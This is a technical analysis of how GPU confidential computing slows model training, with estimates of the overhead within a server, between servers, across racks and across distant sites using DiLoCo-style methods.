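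The mixture-of-experts model's slowdown is also hard to explain by lower bandwidth alone. The exchanges between experts are mostly all-to-all, which slowed by a factor of 1.15 in the paper's tests and gains little from multicast. At that rate, adding 0.24 seconds would take 1.6 seconds of exposed communication in a 2.16-second step, which is a lot for a job the paper calls "tuned". About 7,700 launches would add the same time if each took 31 µs longer and the GPU had to wait for all of them.

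### What FP8 changed

With CC off, Asad and Grunseid's FP8 step took 14.5 seconds, longer than the 13.95 seconds for bf16. Their explanation for FP8's higher overhead therefore fails for this job, because it assumes that FP8 shortens the step, so that the unchanged communication takes up a larger share of it. FP8 is supposed to speed up training because the GPU can multiply one-byte numbers about twice as fast as two-byte ones.

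They also compare FP8 slowdowns of 1.24× with CC on and 1.04× with CC off, but the two ratios measure different things. The 1.24× is the slowdown that CC causes in the FP8 job, while the 1.04× is the FP8 step time divided by the bf16 step time, both with CC off. FP8 was 4 percent slower than bf16 with CC off and 14 percent slower with CC on (18.0/15.8, or 1.14×).

Slow launches could explain why. One-byte numbers cover a narrow range, so the program has to scale each block of data before converting it. The version of FP8 in this test sets the scale from the largest values in recent steps. Tracking those values and converting the data add many short kernels, and the multiplications between them finish sooner, so the CPU has to send more commands in less time.

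Adding 1.65 seconds would take about 53,000 exposed launches at 31 µs each, which is at least plausible. If the job processed its 280,000 tokens in portions of 8,192, that would be about 30 launches per layer for each portion. Asad and Grunseid published no launch counts for training, so this is a guess. Their identical utilization readings count against it, unless the GPUs spent the delay waiting for one another inside communication functions.

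Asad and Grunseid recommend bf16 for confidential training on eight GPUs. That suits this job, which ran faster in bf16 with CC on or off, but not necessarily a job that benefits from FP8. If FP8 cut the same step to 10 seconds and CC still added 3.5 seconds, the step would take 13.5 seconds, compared with 15.8 for bf16 with CC. FP8 would be faster even though its 1.35× slowdown would be worse than any of the B200 results.

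### Why the two studies differ

The fine-tuning jobs lost 18 to 32 percent of their throughput, and the B200 jobs lost 10 to 19 percent. The difference is most likely due to the amount of work per step. A fixed delay of 0.3 seconds would lengthen a 1.73-second step by 17 percent but a 13.95-second step by only 2 percent.

Software probably matters too. Verma and Drean ran NeMo AutoModel with the Transformers library, whose general-purpose code supports many models. Megatron-core and its companion library, TransformerEngine, combine many small operations into larger kernels, so the CPU sends fewer commands for the same arithmetic. Neither team counted kernel launches, which would have been the most direct way to check this explanation.

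The training results aren't enough to tell which GPU generation has the lower overhead. Verma and Drean trained Gemma only on Hopper and Llama only on Blackwell, so the effects of the model and the hardware can't be separated. The highest loss in the table, 32 percent, is on Hopper, but they conclude from their other tests that CC slows Hopper less than Blackwell.

The one job known to use tensor parallelism with bf16 lost 12 percent under CC, while the Gemma jobs, which probably didn't use it, lost 18 and 32 percent. Tensor parallelism should suffer most, because it can hide little of its communication, but a long step with heavy communication can evidently lose less than a short step with light communication.

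A third company, Workshop Labs, has also done post-training (further training of a finished model) on several confidential Hopper GPUs, using Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large mixture-of-experts model. Verma and Drean mention measuring the overhead with Workshop Labs during this training, but they give no figure, and neither company appears to have published one.

Workshop Labs raised the throughput of its training code from 125 to 6,660 tokens per second on one server with eight H200s, according to a forum post by addiefoote8, one of the developers. The first version used fully sharded training, and the team then added expert parallelism and many other improvements. The post doesn't compare throughput with CC on and off, so the overhead can't be calculated from it.

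Software changes raised throughput 53-fold, from 125 to 6,660 tokens per second, which cut the time for 1,000 tokens from 8 seconds to 0.15 seconds. If CC added 0.05 seconds per 1,000 tokens, the slow version would lose 0.6 percent of its throughput and the fast one 25 percent. A low percentage overhead can therefore mean that the training code was slow.

### Choices that lower the overhead

The training tests directly compared only different fine-tuning methods and different number formats. Advice on batch size, parallelism and CUDA graphs comes mostly from tests of model serving.

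Larger batches are the safest of these recommendations. When Verma and Drean served Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s, CC added 118 percent to the time between tokens for a single request with a short prompt, and 49 percent for 32 requests with long prompts. Larger batches should also reduce the overhead in training, because their kernels run longer and hide more of the launch delay. If the GPUs fetch weights from one another, a larger batch also spreads that traffic over more tokens.

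The effect of a larger batch on overhead depends on how the program enlarges it. Gradient accumulation greatly reduced the estimated overhead of Lee and colleagues' GPT-2 job, but it does much less to offset slow kernel launches, because the CPU has to launch every kernel again for each small batch. Processing more examples at once avoids these repeated launches, if the examples fit in memory. With tensor parallelism, the amount of data the GPUs sum grows with the number of tokens, so neither method can reduce the share of time lost to lower bandwidth.

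The evidence for avoiding tensor parallelism is weaker. Asad and Grunseid recommend expert and data parallelism for serving, and write that both, along with pipeline parallelism, "cost essentially nothing under CC". Their mixture-of-experts training job used expert parallelism and took 11 percent longer under CC, compared with 13 percent for their dense model with tensor parallelism. The models and step times differed, so the 2-point gap could have other causes. Nobody has trained the same model with two kinds of parallelism and compared the overheads.

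Results from serving suggest that CUDA graphs could help more. In Verma and Drean's vLLM tests, the overhead was 25 to 35 percentage points higher without them. Tinfoil (2026) describes a similar case, in which the research group Pour Demain ran the roughly 744-billion-weight model GLM-5.1 on eight H200s with a tool that reads the model's internal activity. The overhead was 33 to 38 percent, compared with the 5 to 7 percent that Tinfoil considers typical for serving. According to Verma and Drean, the program had to launch each kernel separately because of the tool.

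Many training programs also launch kernels separately, so they have the same delays to remove. *cp* (ko3n1g, 2026), an update to NVIDIA's training software, added settings with CUDA graph support for training Llama 3 70B with LoRA. Neither team reports using graphs in its training tests. Running that LoRA job with and without graphs, with CC on and off, would show how much of the 30 percent loss on Llama comes from launches and how much would remain after the software improves.

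## Training across several servers

All the training measurements above come from jobs inside one server. Larger jobs also send gradients over a network, so their overhead also depends on how much confidential computing (CC) slows data leaving a server. On current NVIDIA GPUs, CC slows it noticeably because it blocks the direct path between a GPU and the network card.

### The path of a gradient between servers

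With CC off, the network card reads the gradient straight from GPU memory over PCIe and sends it to the other server, where a second card writes it straight into the receiving GPU's memory. NVIDIA calls this GPUDirect RDMA (remote direct memory access), and its *GPUDirect RDMA and GPUDirect Storage* describes it as bypassing the CPU's memory.

With CC on, the gradient has to go through both CPUs. Asad and Grunseid outline this detour, and the individual steps follow from how bounce buffers work:

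1. The sending GPU's copy engine encrypts a chunk of gradients and writes it to the bounce buffer.
2. A CPU core decrypts the chunk into the confidential VM's private memory.
3. A CPU core encrypts it again, with a key shared with the other server's VM, and puts the result where the network card can read it.
4. The network card sends the chunk, and the card in the other server writes it to shared memory there.
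5. A CPU core in the second server decrypts it into that VM's private memory.
6. A CPU core encrypts it for the receiving GPU and places it in the bounce buffer.
7. The receiving GPU's copy engine fetches the chunk and decrypts it.

The chunk is encrypted and decrypted three times, and CPUs perform four of those six operations. The first server can't simply forward what its GPU encrypted, because each GPU shares its keys only with the driver in its own VM.

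NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 list GPUDirect RDMA as "incompatible with CC", separately from the features that a later release might enable. This makes sense for the current design, because the operator controls the network card, which would see plaintext if it could read GPU memory. NVIDIA's operations guide still listed GPUDirect RDMA as unsupported in November 2025.

Newer drivers had not changed this by June 2026. Asad and Grunseid report that turning on CC still blocks GPUDirect RDMA entirely with driver version 595.71.05, which is much newer than the 580.65.06 covered by the release notes. There is no published evidence on later drivers. Confidential Bare Metal, NVIDIA's option without virtual machines, relies on hardware isolation and attestation, according to Sina. It is unclear whether a network card can reach GPU memory in this mode.

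### RDMA without GPUDirect

NVIDIA's notes rule out GPUDirect RDMA on confidential servers, but not RDMA in general. RDMA lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving the operating system's kernel. This greatly reduces the CPU's work, according to the documentation for OKD, a platform for running software on many servers. GPUDirect RDMA extends the technique to GPU memory.

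Two confidential VMs could therefore still use RDMA to move encrypted data between shared areas of their main memory, if the operator gives them suitable network cards. This would speed up step 4 but leave the other six steps unchanged.

CUDA programs normally let the GPU and the network card share a block of pinned memory, but under CC a program can't pin existing memory for the GPU, according to NVIDIA's release notes. Asad and Grunseid conclude that data detoured through CPU memory has to use the same encrypted channel as any other transfer between CPU and GPU, at about 10 GB/s.

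### Encrypting the network traffic

The network between servers also belongs to the operator, so the VMs have to encrypt what they send. They can use TLS, which protects a connection between two programs, or IPsec, which protects traffic between two machines. Both normally run on the CPU. Some network cards can do the encryption themselves, but they need the plaintext, so this is safe only if the card is inside the trust boundary.

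CPUs can probably encrypt network traffic fast enough for the current route through the CPU. Asad and Grunseid report that one core can process about 13.9 GB/s with AES-GCM. If eight GPUs each send and receive 10 GB/s, the server has to encrypt 80 GB/s and decrypt another 80 GB/s, which takes about 12 cores. For comparison, the VM in NVIDIA's serving benchmark had 256 virtual CPUs. With eight network cards running at 50 GB/s in each direction, encryption and decryption would take about 58 cores, not counting packet handling.

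Main memory bandwidth may be a tighter limit. For outgoing data, the GPU writes each byte to memory, CPU cores read and write it twice, and the network card reads it, for six memory accesses. Incoming data also needs six. At 10 GB/s per GPU in each direction, eight GPUs would generate 960 GB/s of memory traffic. Two CPUs of the model in Asad and Grunseid's server can handle roughly 800 GB/s. CPU caches would absorb part of the traffic, but a speed measured on one GPU may not be achievable when all eight use the detour at once.

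This limit is also why GPUDirect RDMA matters with CC off. Without it, data would cross main memory twice in each direction, and eight cards at full speed would need 1,600 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Under this limit, each GPU would get about 25 GB/s instead of 50. Red Hat (2025), describing how to fine-tune language models on OpenShift with GPUDirect RDMA and no CC, writes that the feature can improve performance "dramatically".

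### An estimate for 16 servers

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of confidential training on more than one server, so the overhead can only be estimated from the speeds of the individual links. Asad and Grunseid explicitly exclude transfers between servers from their tests.

Suppose 16 servers with eight GPUs each train a model with 70 billion weights. Each server holds one copy of the model, split across its GPUs with tensor parallelism, and the servers use data parallelism among themselves. At two bytes each, the gradients take up 140 GB per copy, so each GPU holds 17.5 GB. It has to sum these with the matching gradients in the other 15 servers. In a ring of 16, the amount each GPU sends is:

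17.5 GB × 2 × 15/16 ≈ 33 GB

With CC off, each GPU has its own 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) network card. With CC on, the estimate assumes that encrypted transfers to and from the GPU run at either 10 GB/s, which several teams measured, or 4 GB/s, the low end of Verma and Drean's range for the B300. The step takes 10 seconds with CC off, enough time to process about 1.9 million tokens at the speed of Asad and Grunseid's B200s.

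| Path between servers | Speed per GPU | Time for the sum | Slowdown, none hidden | Slowdown, up to 5 s hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, CC off | 50 GB/s | 0.66 s | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| Through main memory, CC off | 25 GB/s | 1.3 s | 1.07× | 1.00× |
| Detour, CC on | 10 GB/s | 3.3 s | 1.26× | 1.00× |
| Slow detour, CC on | 4 GB/s | 8.2 s | 1.75× | 1.32× |

All the slowdowns are estimates. The fourth column assumes that the GPUs wait for the whole sum to finish. The fifth assumes that the backward pass can overlap with up to five seconds of communication, so only the slowest path lengthens the step.

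The estimate rests on several assumptions that could make it too low:

- Each GPU sends and receives at full speed at the same time.
- Main memory and network encryption keep up with all eight GPUs.
- The steps of the detour overlap, so that one piece of data crosses the network while a CPU core decrypts the next.
- The gradients travel in large pieces.

The third assumption has the largest effect. If each piece had to finish one step before the next began, and one core handled each stage of network encryption, the speed would fall to about 2.7 GB/s and the sum would take 12 seconds. With nothing hidden, the slowdown would be about 2.1×. Communication libraries are designed to overlap these steps, but nobody has shown how well they do so with encryption at every stage.

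Chunk size matters less. PyTorch's default gradient buckets hold about 25 MB, which a ring of 16 divides into 1.6 MB chunks. Copying a chunk at 10 GB/s takes about 160 µs, and each transfer has a fixed overhead of about 30 µs, so summing the gradients would take roughly a fifth longer. Larger buckets would avoid most of that added time.

Hiding the communication is also harder with CC on, because copies between CPU and GPU block the thread that issues them, so the training program would need separate threads for the network transfers. The column with five hidden seconds therefore shows what well-designed software might achieve, and existing programs may hide less.

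Using several CUDA contexts per GPU could speed up the detour through main memory. Yin and Wang reached 34 GB/s this way on one B300. In a server with eight busy GPUs, though, main memory bandwidth would probably limit each GPU to well below that speed.

These slowdowns include only network overhead. Asad and Grunseid's dense model took 13 percent longer with confidential computing inside a single server, which would add about 1.3 seconds to the 10-second step. With the 10 GB/s detour and none of the transfer time hidden behind computation, the combined slowdown would be about 1.39×.

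A larger batch reduces the share of time spent on the network, because the gradients stay the same size. If the servers process twice as many tokens per step, the 10 GB/s detour still adds 2.6 seconds, but to a step of about 19 seconds, so the slowdown falls from 1.26× to 1.14×. Gradient accumulation would have the same effect.

### Other kinds of traffic between servers

The next table compares data parallelism with three other ways to divide a job between servers. The comparison uses the same 1.9 million tokens and 128 GPUs, and assumes 8,192 two-byte numbers per token.

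| Method used between servers | Sent per GPU per step | Time at 50 GB/s | Time at 10 GB/s | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline parallelism | 8 GB | 0.2 s | 0.8 s | 0.6 s |
| Data parallelism | 33 GB | 0.7 s | 3.3 s | 2.6 s |
| Fully sharded training | 49 GB | 1.0 s | 4.9 s | 3.9 s |
| Expert parallelism | 59 GB | 1.2 s | 5.9 s | 4.7 s |

With pipeline parallelism, the data for all 1.9 million tokens crosses each boundary between servers, but this data is smaller than the gradients. Pipeline parallelism also leaves servers idle at the start and end of each step, but this overhead is the same with CC on or off.

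Fully sharded training sends 1.5 times as much data between servers as data parallelism does. The servers exchange the weights twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, and then exchange the gradients. This ratio assumes that each piece of the weights enters a server once and reaches the other GPUs there over NVLink.

The row for expert parallelism describes a different model, a mixture of experts with 60 expert layers, in which each token is sent to one other server per layer. These exchanges are the hardest to overlap with computation, because the next layer needs their results. If each token is sent to experts in several servers, the traffic grows in proportion to the number of servers. A team training a large mixture-of-experts model under CC has good reason to keep each token's experts inside one server, but this is possible only if the model fits there.

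An experiment could test much of this by running the same job on two servers in three configurations: CC off with GPUDirect RDMA on, both off, and CC on. The difference between the first two runs would give the overhead of losing the direct path, and the difference between the last two would give the overhead of CC itself, including the slowdown inside each server.

The job would need one confidential VM per server. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its Confidential Containers architecture, a supported way of running these workloads, a multi-GPU setup must assign all the GPUs on a host to a single VM. The VMs would also need to attest to each other before exchanging keys.

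### How TDISP would remove the detour

The detour is needed because a confidential VM treats every attached device as untrusted. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets the VM check a device and then bring it inside the trust boundary. TDISP works with Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware at each end of the link.

*PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication* (2025), a request to add the feature to Linux, assigns key management to a trusted component called a TEE security manager. On AMD machines this is firmware on a separate processor, and on Intel machines it is software in a protected mode of the CPU. The host's Linux driver could install the keys, but the operator controls that driver. When the security manager manages the keys, a confidential VM can later have it certify the device.

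Once the VM accepts a device, the device can read and write the VM's private memory directly. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that this eliminates the bounce buffer, because the PCIe hardware encrypts data in transit. The CPU and GPU must both support the protocol, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic.

If the VM could admit only the GPU, CPU cores would no longer have to decrypt each chunk from the sending GPU or encrypt it for the receiving one, but they would still have to encrypt the network traffic. If the VM could also admit the network card, the card would have access to plaintext and could encrypt that traffic instead. Data would then cross main memory without CPU cores encrypting it.

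Asad and Grunseid expect that GPUDirect RDMA will become available on platforms that support TDISP for both the GPU and the network card. This seems likely, but it requires removing bounce buffers and having two devices that each trust the VM exchange data directly with each other. TDISP protects only the PCIe links, so the network cards would still have to encrypt the traffic between servers.

*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes ITX, an experimental feature of Graphcore's GC200 processor that predates NVIDIA's first confidential GPU. Encryption engines on the chip ran at the full speed of PCIe, and the design did not need a confidential VM on the CPU. On a development board, ITX added less than 5 percent to the time for standard training workloads. This supports the view that encryption at the edge of the chip can add little overhead,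 but the test did not measure traffic between servers.

### TDISP support in late 2026

The necessary parts exist, but no published test combines them with GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper is unclear on whether Blackwell can use TDISP yet. It presents TDISP as an alternative to bounce buffers when the CPU, firmware and driver support it, but elsewhere describes this as a future option. Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system.

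Linux support has arrived in stages. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'* (2025) added PCIe link encryption for AMD machines but only "skeleton support" for two of the operations TDISP needs. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *PCI/TSM*, a set of proposed changes for AMD, lists four phases for the work:

1. Encrypt the PCIe link.
2. Let the VM lock a device's configuration and accept the device.
3. Let the device access the VM's private memory securely.
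4. Check the device's certificates and measurements.

The changes, posted in February 2026, mainly address the second phase. Some also prepare for the third. For example, one by Kardashevskiy stops Linux from forcing accepted devices to use its general bounce buffer. None of the four phases specifically covers direct transfers between two devices, which GPUDirect RDMA needs.

Intel's support was at an earlier stage. *PCIe Link Encryption Establishment via TDX platform services* (2026) proposed 31 changes to provide the first phase on Intel machines. They include a virtual device through which Linux communicates with the TDX firmware. Linux developers merged this piece into a development branch in May (Gao, *Introduce a "tdx_host" device*, 2026). In October, Tom's Hardware reported that Intel would concentrate its confidential computing work on TDX and listed trusted input and output among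 the planned additions (*Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, 2026).

The strongest evidence that the approach is fast comes from a network card. On November 18, 2026, Microsoft demonstrated TDISP with Azure Boost, the hardware that handles networking for its cloud servers. Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* reports up to 400 Gb/s of network bandwidth without bounce buffers, on servers with Intel's sixth-generation Xeon CPUs.

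That is 50 GB/s, the speed of one network card in the 16-server estimate. A server with eight GPUs and a card for each would need eight times as much. The demonstration shows that a confidential VM can use a fast network card directly, but it didn't involve a GPU, so it covers only part of the path between GPUs on different servers. Microsoft doesn't say whether the traffic was encrypted after it left the server, or what the speed was with bounce buffers.

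Microsoft also announced an early preview of a feature that gives its existing confidential VMs more direct access to a network card. The feature lowers latency by bypassing a software layer in the hypervisor. Microsoft lists it separately from the TDISP device and gives no bandwidth figure for it.

### A protected group of 72 GPUs

Another way to reduce the overhead is to send less data over the network. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in one rack with NVLink, compared with eight in a typical Blackwell or Hopper server. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every connection among the rack's GPUs and CPUs, including NVLink. WWT, an NVIDIA partner, calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment and gives its NVLink bandwidth as 3.6 TB/s counting both directions, which is twice Blackwell's.

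A larger group reduces network traffic because more GPUs can combine their gradients over NVLink first. If two racks train the 70-billion-weight model, the 72 GPUs in each rack add up their gradients, and each GPU ends up with the rack's total for 1/72 of the weights, or about 1.9 GB. Each GPU then exchanges its share with one GPU in the other rack, sending 1.9 GB over the network, compared with 33 GB in the 16-server example. The two racks send less per GPU even though they have slightly more GPUs (144 instead of 128).

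With more racks, each GPU sends more data per step, but never over 3.9 GB. Sending that much takes 0.39 seconds at 10 GB/s and 0.08 seconds at 50 GB/s, a difference of about 3 percent of a 10-second step even if no communication overlaps with computation. Data parallelism would still use the slow network path, but the protected rack could make the delay tolerable. Expert parallelism also benefits, because 72 GPUs can hold a much larger mixture-of-experts model than eight can.

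This estimate uses a transfer speed from Blackwell servers with Intel CPUs, and Rubin may be faster or slower. The rack has two GPUs for each NVIDIA Vera CPU, so the path between CPU and GPU differs from the one the Blackwell teams tested. The estimate also assumes that NVLink keeps most of its bandwidth under encryption, as it does on Blackwell.

### What remains between racks

A training run with 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,400 NVL72 racks, each its own protected group. VentureBeat's description of the protected group includes CPUs, GPUs and NVLink but doesn't mention network cards. If the cards remain outside the trust boundary, gradients going to another rack still have to pass through a CPU. It is unclear from the published descriptions of NVL72 whether GPUDirect RDMA works with CC on.

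NVIDIA sells security features for the network itself. According to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* (2026), the platform's BlueField-4 network processors run at up to 800 Gb/s and keep different customers' traffic apart. In November 2026, NVIDIA also introduced Scale-In, which uses the same processors to secure large AI data centers (Albertson, *AI networking adds security*, 2026). Separating traffic protects customers from one another but doesn't by itself hide their data from the operator.

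The claims about Rubin also rest on much less evidence than those about Blackwell. NVIDIA says the rack is in full production, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin among the platforms that support CC. Tech Edition names CoreWeave, Lambda and Oracle among the first adopters. These statements establish that the hardware exists and that NVIDIA offers CC on it, but they include no training times with CC on and off, either within a rack or between two racks.

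## Training across distant sites

A developer can also divide a training run between data centers in different cities, for example to use spare GPUs wherever they are. Confidential computing (CC) should add less overhead here than within a single site, even though every message between sites crosses a long network that somebody else controls. Long-distance links are usually so slow that the encrypted path out of the GPUs can easily keep up with them.

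Inside each site, CC makes training steps take longer and requires data leaving a GPU to pass through the bounce buffer. The slow link between sites adds the same delay with CC on or off. Companies would usually encrypt traffic on that link even without CC, since few would send valuable weights over a public network in plaintext.

Operators sometimes encrypt long links at their routers, but this doesn't protect a customer from the operator, who holds the keys. A confidential VM therefore has to encrypt traffic between sites itself, as it does between servers in one building. At Asad and Grunseid's rate of 13.9 GB/s per core, encryption for a 10 Gb/s link running in both directions would occupy about a fifth of a core.

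### How low-communication training works

Ordinary data parallelism sums gradients at every step, which is impractical over a slow link. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced a method that lets each site train alone for many steps. One round works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data for H steps, using a standard optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes).
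3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The result is the site's update.
4. The sites average their updates.
5. A second optimizer applies the average to the starting weights, and every site begins the next round from the result.

For M sites, the quantity they exchange is:

average update = (1/M) × sum over sites of (starting weights − weights after H steps)

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and two sites finish the round with 0.90 and 0.94. Their updates lower the weight by 0.10 and 0.06, an average of 0.08, so simple averaging would set it to 0.92. DiLoCo's second optimizer also uses momentum, so it moves the weight further if earlier rounds moved it in the same direction.

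An update contains one number per weight, so it is as large as the gradients from a single step. Exchanging it once every H steps therefore cuts total traffic by a factor of H. In the original experiments, eight workers matched fully synchronized training while communicating 500 times less. *DiLoCo* describes the method as a variant of federated averaging, an older technique for training a shared model without pooling the data.

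DiLoCo still sends each update in one burst, so the link is idle for most of the round and then delays training. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) spreads the traffic out. Each site divides its weights into fragments and exchanges one fragment at a time while training continues. The averaged fragment arrives a few steps late, which has little effect on the model if the delay is short.

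In the newest version, sites no longer have to keep pace with one another. Each site sends fragments to a central synchronizer, which combines whatever has arrived and sends the result back (Decoupled DiLoCo team, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). The synchronizer needs only CPUs, but in a confidential run it would have to be inside a confidential VM too, because it holds a full copy of the weights.

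### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

These methods now work for fairly large models. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, and each participant was expected to have at least eight B200s. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pre-training a model with 107 billion weights over a 1 Gb/s network.

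Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization over the same kind of network. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gb/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gb/s for data parallelism.

| Run | Weights | Link speed | Interval between exchanges | Time per exchange |
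|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Not given | 100 steps, 38 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| DiLoCoX (2025) | 107 billion | 1 Gb/s | Not given | Not given |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 0.5 Gb/s down, 0.11 Gb/s up | 30 steps, 20 minutes | 70 seconds |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | 2–5 Gb/s | Not given | Overlaps with training |

According to Lidin and colleagues, the GPUs training INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet, spent about 82 percent of each round computing. The figure for Covenant-72B was 94.5 percent. In an early experiment in *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), four workers on different continents trained for even longer between exchanges, about 67.5 minutes.

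Participants in Covenant-72B exchanged updates often because they compressed them heavily. From every block of 4,096 changes, each participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. It kept the rest and added them to later updates. This reduced an update from 288 GB, at four bytes per weight, to about 2 GB.

That volume doesn't fit the reported times. Uploading 2 GB at 0.11 Gb/s takes about 143 seconds, twice the 70 seconds reported for the whole exchange, and each participant must also download the others' updates. Either the links were faster than stated or part of the transfer happened outside those 70 seconds. The discrepancy hardly matters for CC, because 2 GB crosses a single encrypted path between GPU and CPU in about 0.2 seconds.

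Longer intervals between exchanges can also reduce model quality. Lidin and colleagues write that exchanging every 100 steps, as INTELLECT-1 did, reduces performance somewhat. If a run needs 5 percent more steps to compensate, those steps could easily add more overhead than encrypting its updates.

### An estimate for two sites

Suppose two sites, each with one eight-GPU server, train a model with 70 billion weights, and a step takes 10 seconds with CC off. At two bytes per weight, each site's update is 140 GB. The sites are connected by a 10 Gb/s link, which carries 1.25 GB/s in each direction. They exchange updates every 500 steps, or 5,000 seconds.

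The next table lists the estimated time for each part of a round. The estimates assume that the encrypted path between one GPU and the CPU carries 10 GB/s and that step time increases by 13 percent, as Asad and Grunseid measured for their dense model on one server.

| Part of the round | Estimated time | Share of 5,000 s | With CC off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the update over the link | 112 s | 2.2% | The same |
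| Encrypting it for the network on one core | 10 s | 0.2% | The same, if the sites already encrypt |
| Moving it out through one encrypted GPU path | 14 s | 0.3% | 2.5 s |
| Slower training steps | 650 s | 13% | None |

Most of the overhead comes from slower steps, and that slowdown is unrelated to the distance between sites. A site with several servers would also lose time on traffic between them, because that traffic can't use GPUDirect RDMA when confidential computing is on.

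The 14-second figure is pessimistic because it assumes that the whole update leaves through one GPU before the network starts sending. If all eight GPUs send their own shares, the time falls to about 1.75 seconds. Loading the averaged update back onto the GPUs takes about as long. Software can also send one piece over the network while the next leaves the GPU, so that almost all of the encryption time overlaps with the 112-second network transfer.

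The interval between exchanges matters far more than encryption does:

| Steps between exchanges | Time added by the link | Time added by one encrypted path, if not hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,120% | 140% |
| 30 | 37% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 11% | 1.4% |
| 500 | 2.2% | 0.3% |

With an exchange at every step, a 10-second step takes 122 seconds without CC, and the encrypted path would add at most another 14 seconds. The link alone causes a 12.2× slowdown, but an engineer who measured only the confidential run might attribute the full slowdown of more than 13× to encryption.

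Streaming can also hide the transfer time over the link. If the sites divide the 140 GB into 24 fragments and exchange one per step, each fragment is about 5.8 GB. A fragment takes 4.7 seconds to cross the link and 0.6 seconds to cross one encrypted path, so both transfers fit inside a 10-second step if the copies run on their own threads.

### When encryption limits the speed

When the pieces of an update flow through the GPU path and the network at the same time, the slower of the two sets the pace:

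transfer time ≈ size of the update / min(link speed, combined speed of the encrypted paths)

Encryption limits the speed only where the link between sites is faster than the combined encrypted paths of all the GPUs at a site. If the sites differ, the one with the slowest combined path sets the limit. One path of 10 GB/s carries 80 Gb/s, so a server with eight GPUs can send 640 Gb/s. The number of GPUs a site needs to fill the link is the link speed divided by 80 Gb/s, rounded up. A 10 Gb/s link needs one GPU, and an 800 Gb/s link needs ten.

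| Connection | Link speed | Combined encrypted paths | What limits the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home connection, one GPU | 0.2 Gb/s | 80 Gb/s | Link |
| Link between cloud regions, one server | 5 Gb/s | 640 Gb/s | Link |
| Fast private link, one server per site | 800 Gb/s | 640 Gb/s | Encryption |
| Fast private link, two servers per site | 800 Gb/s | 1,280 Gb/s | Link |

Shokarev (2025), in *Training over 50km 800GE Links with PTX Routers*, connected sites 50 km apart with 800 Gb/s links and tested them with an NCCL all-reduce. With one confidential server at each end, encryption would be slightly slower than the link, so sending 140 GB would take 1.75 seconds instead of 1.4. The extra 0.35 seconds would lengthen a 10-second step by 3.5 percent if the sites exchanged gradients at every step and overlapped none of the transfer with computation.

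Fast links normally connect large sites, where the GPUs' combined encrypted paths are much faster than the links. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B on 3,072 GPUs across two data centers about 1,000 km apart and kept over 96 percent of the throughput of a single site. NVIDIA doesn't mention CC in its account. If about 1,500 GPUs at each site had encrypted paths of 80 Gb/s apiece, the combined speed per site would be 120,000 Gb/s, equal to 150 links of 800 Gb/s.

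CC could still slow that job considerably. The servers within each data center have to add up their gradients before the sites exchange them, and this traffic would take the slow route through CPU memory at every step. More of the overhead would come from these connections, which are a few meters long, than from the long link between sites.

### Contributors with home connections

Home connections are at the other end of the range. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8.6 billion weights over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. They required a connection of 200 Mb/s with a round-trip delay of 80 milliseconds.

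Data parallelism would be impractically slow on such links. The gradients take up about 17 GB at two bytes each, and a ring all-reduce sends nearly twice that, which would take about 23 minutes at 200 Mb/s. Agora instead uses pipeline parallelism and compresses the data passing between layers by a factor of about 100. Machines with the same layers periodically average a small part of their weights in the background.

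The run processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a centralized H100 system. The lost efficiency came from the network, uneven hardware and machines that joined and left, not from CC. If the contributors had used CC, a single GPU's encrypted path would have been 400 times as fast as the home connection. The fixed overhead of an encrypted transfer, about 30 µs, is also tiny compared with a delay of 80 ms.

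This case is hypothetical, because NVIDIA offers CC on data-center and professional GPUs but not on the consumer models most contributors had. On a GPU that supports CC, slower kernel launches could still matter. Agora also recorded 669 arrivals during the run, and with CC each arriving machine would first have to start a confidential VM and pass attestation.

### Traffic that stays inside a site

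The rule covers only data that crosses the long link. Low-communication methods also move data between GPU and CPU for other reasons, and these transfers can be much larger than the update.

In Decoupled DiLoCo, each site copies its whole model to CPU memory after every step, so that the synchronizer can collect a fragment while training continues. Google ran this on its own TPU chips. On the eight-GPU server in the example above, each GPU would copy 17.5 GB per step, which would take an estimated 0.3 seconds with CC off and 1.75 seconds with CC on. If the program couldn't overlap the copy with computation, turning CC on would lengthen a 10-second step by about 14 percent. Copying only the fragment due for exchange would cut the copy time to less than 0.1 seconds.

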